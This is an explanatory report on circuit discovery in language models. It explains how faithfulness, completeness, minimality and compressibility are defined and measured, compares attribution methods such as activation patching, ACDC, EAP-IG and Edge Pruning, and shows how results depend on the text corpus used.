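# Circuit discovery in language models: how faithfulness, minimality and compressibility are measured, and why the results depend on the corpus

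## What a circuit is and what makes one good

A circuit is a subset of a language model's parts that can reproduce one of the model's behaviours with everything else switched off. Researchers study circuits in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs by examining its internal computation. A language model has too many parts to examine together, so researchers pick one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the parts that produce it. If a few dozen parts out of many thousands suffice, a person can study them.

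Beyond this, "circuit" has no fixed technical meaning. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat it as an operational term, meaning that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they divide the model into parts, select among them and measure whether the selection still behaves like the model.

### The model as a graph

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately.

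Circuit research relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each head or MLP block reads from the stream, computes an output and adds it back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own term to the sum.

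Since the stream is a sum, one can separate it into its terms and see which earlier outputs a given head receives. This gives a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one node reads another's output. Every node reads the whole stream, so it has an edge from every earlier node. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers have studied more than any other model, has only 12 layers with 12 heads each, yet *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The count is this high partly because each head takes three separate inputs, called its query, key and value, and each input has its own incoming edges. A component is anything one can keep or remove: a layer, a head, an MLP block, a single neuron or a single edge.

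After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities for the next token, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The difference between two candidate words' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 0 means the words are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means the first is about 20 times as likely as the second.

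### The indirect object task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not with "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), because it uses real English but has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the circuit they found remains the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside a model.

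GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" roughly 35 times as likely as "John" on a typical prompt.

Experiments on the task need a second prompt for comparison. The name-swapped counterfactual prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and its right answer is "John". Only one word changes, and the length and grammar stay the same, so any difference in the model's activity between the two prompts comes from who is giving the apple. Zhang and Nanda (2023) used this kind of corruption in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Other researchers put in a third name instead ("Sally gave an apple to"), which leaves the prompt with no right answer.

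Wang and colleagues traced the circuit back from the logits to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, detect the same repetition in a different way. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. Backup name movers do little in normal operation but take over when the regular ones fail, so disabling all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

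The choice of counterfactual prompt affects which of these heads a researcher finds. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so only a prompt with three unrelated names reveals the parts that detect repetition. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that a standard ranking of heads by effect puts an induction head second with the three-name prompt, but puts none of the four induction heads in the top 26 with the swapped prompt.

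Wang and colleagues report that their circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of an attention head and a token position. This percentage excludes the MLP blocks, all of which they left running. They note that the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

### Ablation

Researchers test a circuit by running the model on a prompt and ablating every component outside the circuit, which means replacing its output with zero, with an average over other prompts, or with its output on the counterfactual prompt. The components inside the circuit compute as usual, but on a mix of real and replaced values. The researchers then compare the resulting logits with those of the unmodified model. If the circuit is right, the model should still answer "Mary" even when the rest of the network carries signals from a sentence whose answer is "John". For circuits made of edges, Hanna and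 colleagues write the input to a node v as Σ [i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u], summed over all edges e from earlier nodes u to v. Here i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt. Setting every i_e to 1 gives the model's normal run on the original prompt, and setting every i_e to 0 gives its run on the counterfactual prompt.

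### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that a circuit should pass. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference over IOI sentences after ablating everything outside C.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the model does, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, where F(M) and F(C) are the model's and the circuit's scores on the task. The circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild" scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, and so kept 87% of the performance.

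A circuit can be faithful and still omit mechanisms the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, either of which is enough. A circuit with only the first is perfectly faithful, but anyone who studied it would wrongly expect the model to break when that mechanism breaks. Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. Formally, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, where "∖ K" means with K ablated as well. In the two-mechanism example, if K is the whole first mechanism, the circuit is left empty and fails, while the model still does the job with the second.

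Nobody can try every K, since even 26 whole heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed both tests. Then they searched greedily for the most damaging K, adding one part at a time, and found sets for which circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit fails this harder test.

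A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant components. For every component v in C, there should be some set K of other circuit components such that |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large, meaning that removing v makes a difference once K has been removed. The set K is needed because backup components matter only when other components are missing. (The running text of the paper gives the first term as F(C ∖ {v}), but this looks like a slip, because the worked example and the plotted scores both follow the version given here.) Every head in the IOI circuit met this criterion, though some only narrowly, with the smallest effects around 1% of the original logit difference.

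### Compressibility

Compressibility, which none of these tests measures, is how small a share of the model can reproduce its behaviour on a given corpus at a stated level of faithfulness. It is measured by searching for smaller circuits. Compressibility is a property of the model and the corpus, whereas minimality is a property of a single circuit and requires each of its parts to make some difference.

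A circuit can pass the minimality test without being the smallest faithful circuit, as Wang and colleagues' results show. Their full circuit of 26 heads passes the test, and its logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's. For comparison, they built a cruder circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. By their description it has 13 heads, all of them also in the full circuit, and its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's. They included the backup heads in the full circuit for completeness, and the smaller circuit did much worse when they knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads. The smaller circuit is still the better guide to how far the behaviour compresses.

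Niels and Iván, who examined the three criteria in a post on the forum LessWrong, give a toy example that involves no backups. One component, A, solves a task by itself, two others always output −1 and +1, and the model adds up all three outputs. Removing either constant makes the sum wrong, so each passes the minimality test, even though removing both changes nothing. The circuit of all three components is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, and so is the circuit of A alone. Because the test checks components one at a time, it cannot detect a group whose members can only be removed together.

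A minimal circuit can also be large for the less contrived reason that the behaviour draws on much of the model. If half of all edges each contribute a little that nothing else supplies, a circuit made of those edges is minimal, but the behaviour does not compress well.

The literature does not use separate terms for minimality and compressibility. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal faithful subgraph, and by "minimal" they mean small. They aim for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges (about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 Small) and at least 85% of its performance. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), also uses "minimality" to mean small size. This report calls that property compressibility.

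### A task is a set of texts

All of these formulas involve an average over a dataset. F(C) is the mean logit difference over a collection of sentences, D, so F(C; D) would be more accurate notation. The dataset is also the only definition of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task such as "arithmetic addition" is a human concept that circuit researchers never specify formally, and that a dataset stands in for it. Wang and colleagues represented indirect object identification with 15 sentence templates, each with the two names in either order, filled from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects.

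Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on passages slightly outside their templates, adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the giving. The task is the same to an English speaker, but both names now occur twice. The model's average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. These results are for the full model, with nothing ablated. Because a circuit's faithfulness is measured against the full model's performance, a statement such as "this circuit is 87% faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the sentences used.

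Researchers use texts at two points in the procedure. They rank components and choose which to keep on the discovery corpus, then measure the finished circuit's faithfulness on the scoring corpus. Wang and colleagues drew both from the same templates. Later work separates them more carefully, because a selection procedure can favour components that happen to help on its particular examples. Rai and colleagues use 600 prompts for discovery and 200 held-out prompts for scoring in each variant of a task. Mueller and colleagues provide 10,000 IOI prompts for discovery and keep a private test set whose names and objects do not appear in the public data.

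Scoring a circuit on held-out prompts of the same kind only checks whether it fits more than the particular prompts sampled. The scoring corpus can also differ deliberately from the discovery corpus. For example, a circuit discovered on sentences with two people can be scored on sentences with three. A low score does not necessarily mean that the discovery went wrong, because the model may use different components for the two kinds of sentence.

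## How components are scored and selected

In most circuit discovery, researchers first score every component by how much it contributes to the behaviour, then use the scores to choose which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical procedure. Separating the two stages is useful because either can fail while the other works. Good scores are of little use if the selection rule picks components that do not connect to each other, and a rule that relies on scores cannot recover a component whose score is wrongly near zero.

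Researchers score components because there are too many possible circuits to test. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and each can be in or out of a circuit, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits. Scoring edges one at a time takes only 32,491 measurements, but it assumes that an edge's effect on its own is a guide to its usefulness alongside others. Backup components show that this assumption can be false. Researchers don't need scores to choose among whole layers, because GPT-2 Small has only 12 and they can test all 4,096 subsets.

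### Activation patching

The most direct way to score a component is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run, it processes the counterfactual prompt, and the researcher stores every component's output. In the patched run, the model processes the original prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the stored value and lets the model recompute everything after it. The component's score is the change in some metric, usually the logit difference, between the clean run and the patched run. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "John" in the clean run and 2.5 higher after the researcher patches one head, that head's score is 1.0.

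Patching an edge is more selective than patching a head because it changes only what one later component receives from the head. Every other component still gets the head's original output. Researchers can then tell which of a head's connections matter, but they need many more patched runs. Scoring every edge of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts takes about 32 million.

Patching gives an exact score, but only for the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays the same. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Patching either edge alone changes nothing, so both score zero, and a researcher who drops all low-scoring edges loses both. Hanna and colleagues use exact patching scores to judge faster approximations, but they warn that circuits built from these scores are imperfect for reasons like this.

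### ACDC

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests each edge in the context of what has already gone. It starts from the full graph and, as Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, describe it, works back from the last layer. At each edge e it compares the output of the remaining graph C with and without that edge, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It deletes the edge for good if

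KL(M ‖ C ∖ {e}) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ

where M is the full model's distribution over next tokens and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. Going backwards saves some tests, because once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output.

ACDC handles the two redundant edges better than one-at-a-time patching. It deletes the first edge it tests, since the behaviour survives without it, and keeps the second because deleting that one too would break the behaviour. Which edge it keeps depends on the order of testing, so a different order can yield a different circuit from the same model and prompts.

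The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total damage. With τ at 0.001 nats and 30,000 deleted edges, the circuit could drift up to 30 nats from the model, so the bound is too loose to be useful. In practice, researchers have to try several values of τ and compare the size and faithfulness of the resulting circuits.

ACDC takes a lot of compute on large models because it needs a forward pass for every candidate edge, and the number of edges grows quickly with model size. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. They say ACDC is practical only for up to a few hundred examples and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

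### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the patching scores at once from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if a given input moved slightly. Multiplying that rate by the distance the input would actually move gives an estimate of the total change. For an edge from an earlier component u to a later component v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L(s)

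Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the original prompt s and the counterfactual prompt, and ∇_v L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. The loss L is the task metric with its sign flipped, so a positive score means patching the edge would hurt performance. The calculation takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

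The EAP estimate is accurate if the loss is close to linear between the original and counterfactual prompts, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, suppose the loss is L = max(0, 1 − a), where a is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is zero and so is the EAP score. EAP can therefore give a score of zero to a component that the model needs, if small changes to the component's output don't affect the loss.

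Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

In this formula, z and z′ without subscripts are the token vectors at the model's input, so the model runs on blends of the two prompts, from mostly counterfactual to fully original. In the one-number example, five steps put a at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is −1 at the two lowest values and 0 at the rest, so it averages −0.4, and the score is −2 × −0.4 = 0.8, reasonably close to the true change of 1. Hanna and colleagues also chose five steps for real models. In theory, EAP-IG then takes about five times as much compute as EAP, which is still far less than patching each edge.

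Averaging gradients also lets EAP-IG use the KL divergence between the patched model and the normal model as its loss, which plain EAP cannot do. This divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP takes its gradient at that point, so every edge would score zero. EAP-IG takes most of its gradients at other points, where the gradient need not be zero.

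Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On their faithfulness scale, 1 means the circuit performs like the full model and 0 means it performs like the model on the counterfactual prompt. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task metric. It led by about 0.1 for small circuits on a task about picking a later year, and by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on a task about naming the country a capital belongs to. On indirect object identification, both plateaued at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

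EAP-IG has an advantage because it agreed better with exact patching among the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes do more harm to the circuit. It did not consistently estimate the exact patching effects with less error than EAP, and EAP's ranking of all 32,491 edges was closer to the exact ranking. But most of those edges are irrelevant, and the order they are ranked in doesn't affect the circuit.

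### Learned masks

The methods so far test or score edges individually. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning instead treats the whole circuit as something to optimize. It lets each edge's mask i_e, which so far was 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for one outside it, take any value in between. An edge can then be 70% original and 30% counterfactual, which makes no sense as a circuit but allows training by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only the masks. The loss is

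KL(M ‖ C) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges the masks currently remove and t is the target share. Training adjusts the masks to lower this loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so that falling short of the target gets steadily more expensive. The masks come from a distribution that puts a good deal of its probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 settles the rest.

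Training the masks together lets the method handle the two redundant edges. The sparsity terms remove one, and the KL term then keeps the other. On a version of indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues report circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. They also scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B, where a circuit with about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,550, matched the full model at evaluating Boolean expressions. The method needs more memory because each component receives its own mixture of original and counterfactual values, so the program has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum.

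DiscoGP, the method in "Functional Faithfulness in the Wild", puts masks on individual weights as well as edges, and removes parts by setting them to zero. Its loss has three terms. The faithfulness term is −Σ log p_C(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the full model's own answer to prompt x, and it falls as the circuit becomes more confident in that answer. The completeness term applies to what is left of the model after taking the circuit out:

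−Σ_x Σ_k (1/K) log p_{M∖C}(y_k | x)

One loss term is lowest when the model without the circuit guesses, giving each of the K possible answers a probability of 1/K. The sparsity term penalizes the share of weights and edges that the circuit keeps.

The completeness term affects which components are selected. Edge Pruning's objective doesn't reward keeping a backup head that does nothing while the main heads work, and its sparsity terms favor removing it. DiscoGP's loss penalizes leaving a working backup head out of the circuit, because the rest of the model can then use it to solve the task. Yu and colleagues report circuits that perform almost perfectly alone and whose removal reduces the model's performance to chance.

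With masks this fine, an optimizer can switch off any of a hundred million individual weights, so it might produce a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the full model never does. Matching the full model's answers does not rule this out, and the concern is more serious the more freedom the masks have.

### How these methods rank now

The methods above date from 2023 and 2024, except for activation patching, which is older. In 2025, Arad and colleagues organized a shared task that used Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and tested methods on private data. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Three teams entered eight methods. The results tables don't include ACDC or DiscoGP, so the comparison mostly covers gradient methods and ways to improve on them.

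The benchmark results support using integrated gradients, though the advantage over plain EAP depends on the measure. On the measure of how closely circuits track the full model, EAP-IG beat EAP on four of eleven pairings of a model and a task, tied on four and lost on three. On the other measure, which rewards circuits for doing the task strongly, EAP-IG did better on all eleven. The largest improvement in closeness came on indirect object identification in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, where the distance from the full model fell from 0.15 to 0.02, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

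By the measure of strong performance, exact patching found better circuits than EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small but worse ones on both Qwen-2.5 tasks where the tables include it. If only individual effects mattered, EAP-IG should not beat exact patching, because it approximates the effects that exact patching measures. The Qwen-2.5 results therefore suggest that the main limitation is in how a set of components is chosen from their individual effects.

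The submissions mostly refined existing methods. One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores, then averaged the resulting scores with those of three EAP variants. It came first or joint first for strong performance on all three pairings it entered. Without the averaging, Edge Pruning started from the same scores was no closer to the full model than EAP-IG alone on indirect object identification, with a distance of 0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5.

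Another team scored entire paths from input to output. On indirect object identification, its circuits did very well in GPT-2 Small, with a distance of 0.02, but very badly in Qwen-2.5, with a distance of 0.57. Results on GPT-2 Small do not transfer readily enough to justify how much the literature relies on that model.

RelP is the main new method in 2026. Like EAP, it multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a copy of the model whose attention patterns, normalization factors and activation gates are frozen at their current values. Freezing them makes the copy linear in the parts where flat or curved regions would otherwise distort the gradient. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all their settings with one backward pass instead of ten,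 and report that it is the best attribution method on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library with 13 discovery algorithms and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They class RelP as a research method because they have validated their version only on GPT-2 and indirect object identification. The six algorithms they class as stable include ACDC and IBCircuit. IBCircuit learns a mask and needs no counterfactual prompts, which helps when nobody can write a sensible counterfactual for the behaviour being studied.

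### From scores to a circuit

Before selecting edges, a researcher has to combine scores from many prompts and token positions into one number per edge, which can be misleading even when the individual scores are good. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the edge looks unimportant. Summing can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Letting scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% from using a different sample of the data. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. The paper proposes scoring each edge separately at each position. On the task of picking a later year, this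 gave equally faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

The simplest selection rule is to sort the edges by signed or absolute score and keep the top k. Signed scores favour edges that help the model get the right answer, so the circuit performs better, possibly better than the full model. But sorting by them leaves out components such as the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit but are still part of how the model works. Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores to keep these components. One shared-task team combined the two methods, reserving a fixed proportion of places for the top positive edges.

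Top-k selection can also leave disconnected edges in a circuit. An edge from head A to head B contributes nothing if A receives no original signal or if B has no route to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete disconnected parts after selection. On subject-verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges and cut the circuit of 1,000 edges to 807. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and little else works without that edge. A circuit should therefore be described by the number of edges that remain after deletion, which can be much smaller than the number selected.

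Greedy construction partly avoids this problem. It starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, so every edge it adds has a path to the output. Hanna and colleagues found that this produced more faithful circuits than taking the top k edges. But it does not guarantee a path from the input, so the greedy version of EAP still included the same disconnected heads on subject-verb agreement.

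A score cut-off keeps every edge that scores above a fixed value, so the circuit's size varies with the task. This is an advantage if some behaviours need more of the model than others. The value is hard to choose because a score of 0.01 means something different when the metric is a difference in probabilities than when it is a difference in logits.

More elaborate selection rules try to correct for unreliable scores. One shared-task team recomputed EAP-IG scores on repeated resamples of the training prompts and found that some edges changed sign between samples. It removed these edges and chose among the rest by integer linear programming, which optimizes the whole selection at once under explicit constraints. Arad and colleagues single out this submission for its closeness to the full model, but it does not always do better than simpler methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1,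 its distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

None of these rules searches for the smallest sufficient set, meaning the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. For edges, the practical substitute is to test increasingly large circuits along a single ranking and stop at the first that reaches that level. Its size is an upper bound on the minimum, because a smaller circuit that doesn't follow the ranking may also reach it.

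### Selecting whole layers

When the components are whole layers, the search can be exact. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a researcher can run all 4,096 subsets on a set of texts and pick the smallest that passes, without scoring individual layers. This soon becomes impractical in deeper models, because a 24-layer model has 16.8 million subsets and a 36-layer model has about 69 billion. Searching only for small sets of layers to remove is still feasible in larger models, since there are just 7,140 ways to remove three layers out of 36.

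Skipping a layer is easy to describe in terms of the residual stream. Layer l receives the stream x_l, and its attention heads and MLP block add their outputs a_l and m_l:

x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l

Removing the layer makes x_{l+1} = x_l. The residual stream still contains everything earlier layers added, which is why a transformer can lose a layer and still produce fluent text. But all later layers now read a stream without the removed layer's two terms, so their outputs change too. The total effect is the loss of those terms plus the resulting changes in later layers.

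Single-layer scores do not add up because removing one layer changes how later layers behave. In the preprint *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026), an independent researcher, deleted layers from the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The intact model's perplexity was 19.19. Deleting layer 5, 15 or 13 alone raised it by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5% respectively. If these effects were independent, they would compound to about 18%, but deleting all three layers together raised perplexity by 22.3%.

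Other cases are more severe. One deletion rule scores every layer once, on a small calibration text. In the same model, it rates layers 2 and 3 as the least important, and removing both raises perplexity by 63.2%. A version that rescores the remaining layers after each deletion removes layers 3 and 14 instead, and perplexity rises by 11.7%. When five layers are removed, the increases are 752.6% without rescoring and 43.0% with it. Because the two versions differ only in the rescoring, these results are strong evidence that scores go out of date once a layer has been removed.

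Garcia also compared three ways of choosing which layers to delete. Guided removal picks layers that can be swapped with a neighbour with little effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence, and avoids picking adjacent layers. Anti-guided removal picks the layers whose swaps do the most damage. Random removal picks layers at random, and its results are averages over five draws, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

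| Layers removed | Guided | Random | Anti-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.26 (+5.6%) | 20.18 ± 0.24 (+5.2%) | 9,861 |
| 2 | 21.62 (+12.7%) | 24.68 ± 5.28 (+28.6%) | 9,341 |
| 3 | 23.39 (+21.9%) | 23.92 ± 0.84 (+24.7%) | 35,552 |
| 4 | 25.40 (+32.4%) | 27.94 ± 3.44 (+45.6%) | 31,022 |
| 5 | 29.24 (+52.4%) | 38.19 ± 7.21 (+99.0%) | 31,235 |

The anti-guided results are clear, because a perplexity above 30,000 is close to what random guessing would give with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The first layer seems to be especially important. When Garcia deleted it, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 49% to zero, while deleting layer 5 lowered it by less than five percentage points.

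Garcia overstates the case for guided over random removal. When one layer was removed, random choice did slightly better. With two, three or four removed, the guided result was within one standard deviation of the random average, and only with five was it further away. Five random draws are also very few, and the averages are noisy enough that removing two layers came out worse than removing three. The table supports the claim that a few layers are indispensable and a good score avoids removing them, but it is much weaker evidence that the score can rank the other layers.

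Garcia's evidence that swap distance predicts the harm from deletion is mixed. Across all pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, the rank correlation between swap distance and the harm to performance from deletion was −0.229. Garcia takes this as support, but the correlation should be positive if a low distance is supposed to predict little harm. It was positive in the larger models Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B, at between 0.48 and 0.78.

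The kind of swap also matters. Exchanging two layers keeps both running, while copying one over the other removes one layer's computation. In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers chosen by exchange raised perplexity by 10.2%, and deleting three chosen by copying raised it by 48.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were similar, at 40.3% and 39.1%. A researcher could not have predicted whether the choice of swap would make a difference in a new model.

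Searching over combinations of layers helps compensate for unreliable scores, but most of the apparent gain in Garcia's test on Qwen3-8B came from the choice of text. Garcia used a beam search, which carries the three best partial selections forward at each step instead of one. With five layers removed, perplexity rose by 20.9%, compared with 46.3% for the deletion rule with rescoring, but the beam search had chosen its layers by their perplexity on the test text. When both methods used the same training text to choose layers, perplexity rose by 30.0% with beam search and 32.3% with the deletion rule, a difference well within the error bars.

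Even a perfect search over layers gives a coarse picture. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each layer is 8.3% of the total, so circuit size can only change in steps of 8.3%. If a behaviour depends on one head in each of six layers, the smallest layer-level circuit is half the model and includes 66 irrelevant heads. A layer's score also combines the effects of all its parts. When a name mover head and a negative name mover head are in the same layer, their effects partly cancel, so the layer may look unimportant even though both heads matter.

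Finer units can show how concentrated a behaviour is. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Even within the MLP block, circuits made of internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, though both describe the same computation.

Garcia draws the opposite conclusion about heads, that working below the level of the layer offers no advantage. Garcia swapped single heads between similar layers of GPT-2-Medium 80 times, and each swap changed the output by less than 0.005 nats. Garcia calls the heads uniform, but in the most similar pair of layers the largest effect was eight times the smallest. The test also covered only five pairs of layers, all of which Garcia had already found to be interchangeable, and used general text as prompts.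 Swapping a head that matters only for working out who gave what to whom would be unlikely to change the output much on such text.

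## Measuring faithfulness by comparing outputs

For every prompt, GPT-2 Small assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Running a circuit with the rest of the model ablated produces a second list of probabilities. Measures of faithfulness differ mainly in how much of the two lists they compare. KL divergence compares the full lists, the logit difference compares only two tokens, and accuracy depends only on which token ranks first. A circuit can therefore score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

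### KL divergence

On a single prompt, the KL divergence between the full model M and a circuit C is

KL(M ‖ C) = Σ_i p_M(i) ln[p_M(i) / p_C(i)]

Here p_M(i) and p_C(i) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Researchers average the KL divergence over the scoring corpus, so the result also depends on the mix of texts. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

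KL divergence is in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. For tokens drawn from the full model's distribution, the circuit's probability is, on (geometric) average, e^(−KL) times the model's. That is about 90% of the model's probability at 0.1 nats and 37% at 1 nat.

KL divergence depends on the order of M and C. If the model gives two tokens 50% each and the circuit gives them 99% and 1%, KL(M ‖ C) is 1.61 nats and KL(C ‖ M) is 0.64. Putting the full model first heavily penalizes a circuit for giving almost no probability to a token that is likely under the model. The reverse order penalizes a circuit more for giving probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues put the full model first, as ACDC does, whereas *Circuit Compositions* (2024) appears to put the circuit first. Readers can't compare KL values from two papers without checking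 which order each uses.

Researchers also have to choose which token positions to score. Bayat Makou and colleagues use only the final position, which suits a task like indirect object identification (IOI), where the answer is the next word after the prompt. Averaging over all positions would understate a difference at the final one. If a circuit is 1.4 nats from the model at the end of a 14-token prompt and matches it everywhere else, the average is only 0.1 nats. The average would also count it against the circuit if it failed to predict "store" earlier in the sentence, which is irrelevant to the task. On ordinary text, though, averaging is the natural choice because the model has to predict the next token at every position.

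*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies the circuits behind steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. It measures faithfulness with the normalized logit difference, averaged only over the response positions where steering changes which token the model would pick.

### Normalized logit difference

A logit difference of 3 may be large for one task and small for another. To put tasks on a common scale, Rai and colleagues follow earlier work and define faithfulness as

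f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches the empty circuit. (It also matters whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing, which the next section covers.)

The scores are easy to misread because the empty circuit often favors one answer. With the name-swapped counterfactual prompt, its logit difference is about as large as the full model's, but favors "John" instead of "Mary". If the two logit differences are −3.56 and 3.56, a circuit with a difference of zero scores 0.5, and a circuit that scores 0.4 gives the wrong name the higher logit. On this scale, Wang and colleagues' circuit would score 0.94. They report 87%, which is the score when m(∅) is set to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness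 Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls this version "logit difference recovered". A negative logit difference recovered means that the circuit favors the wrong answer, whereas a negative f means that it does worse than the empty circuit.

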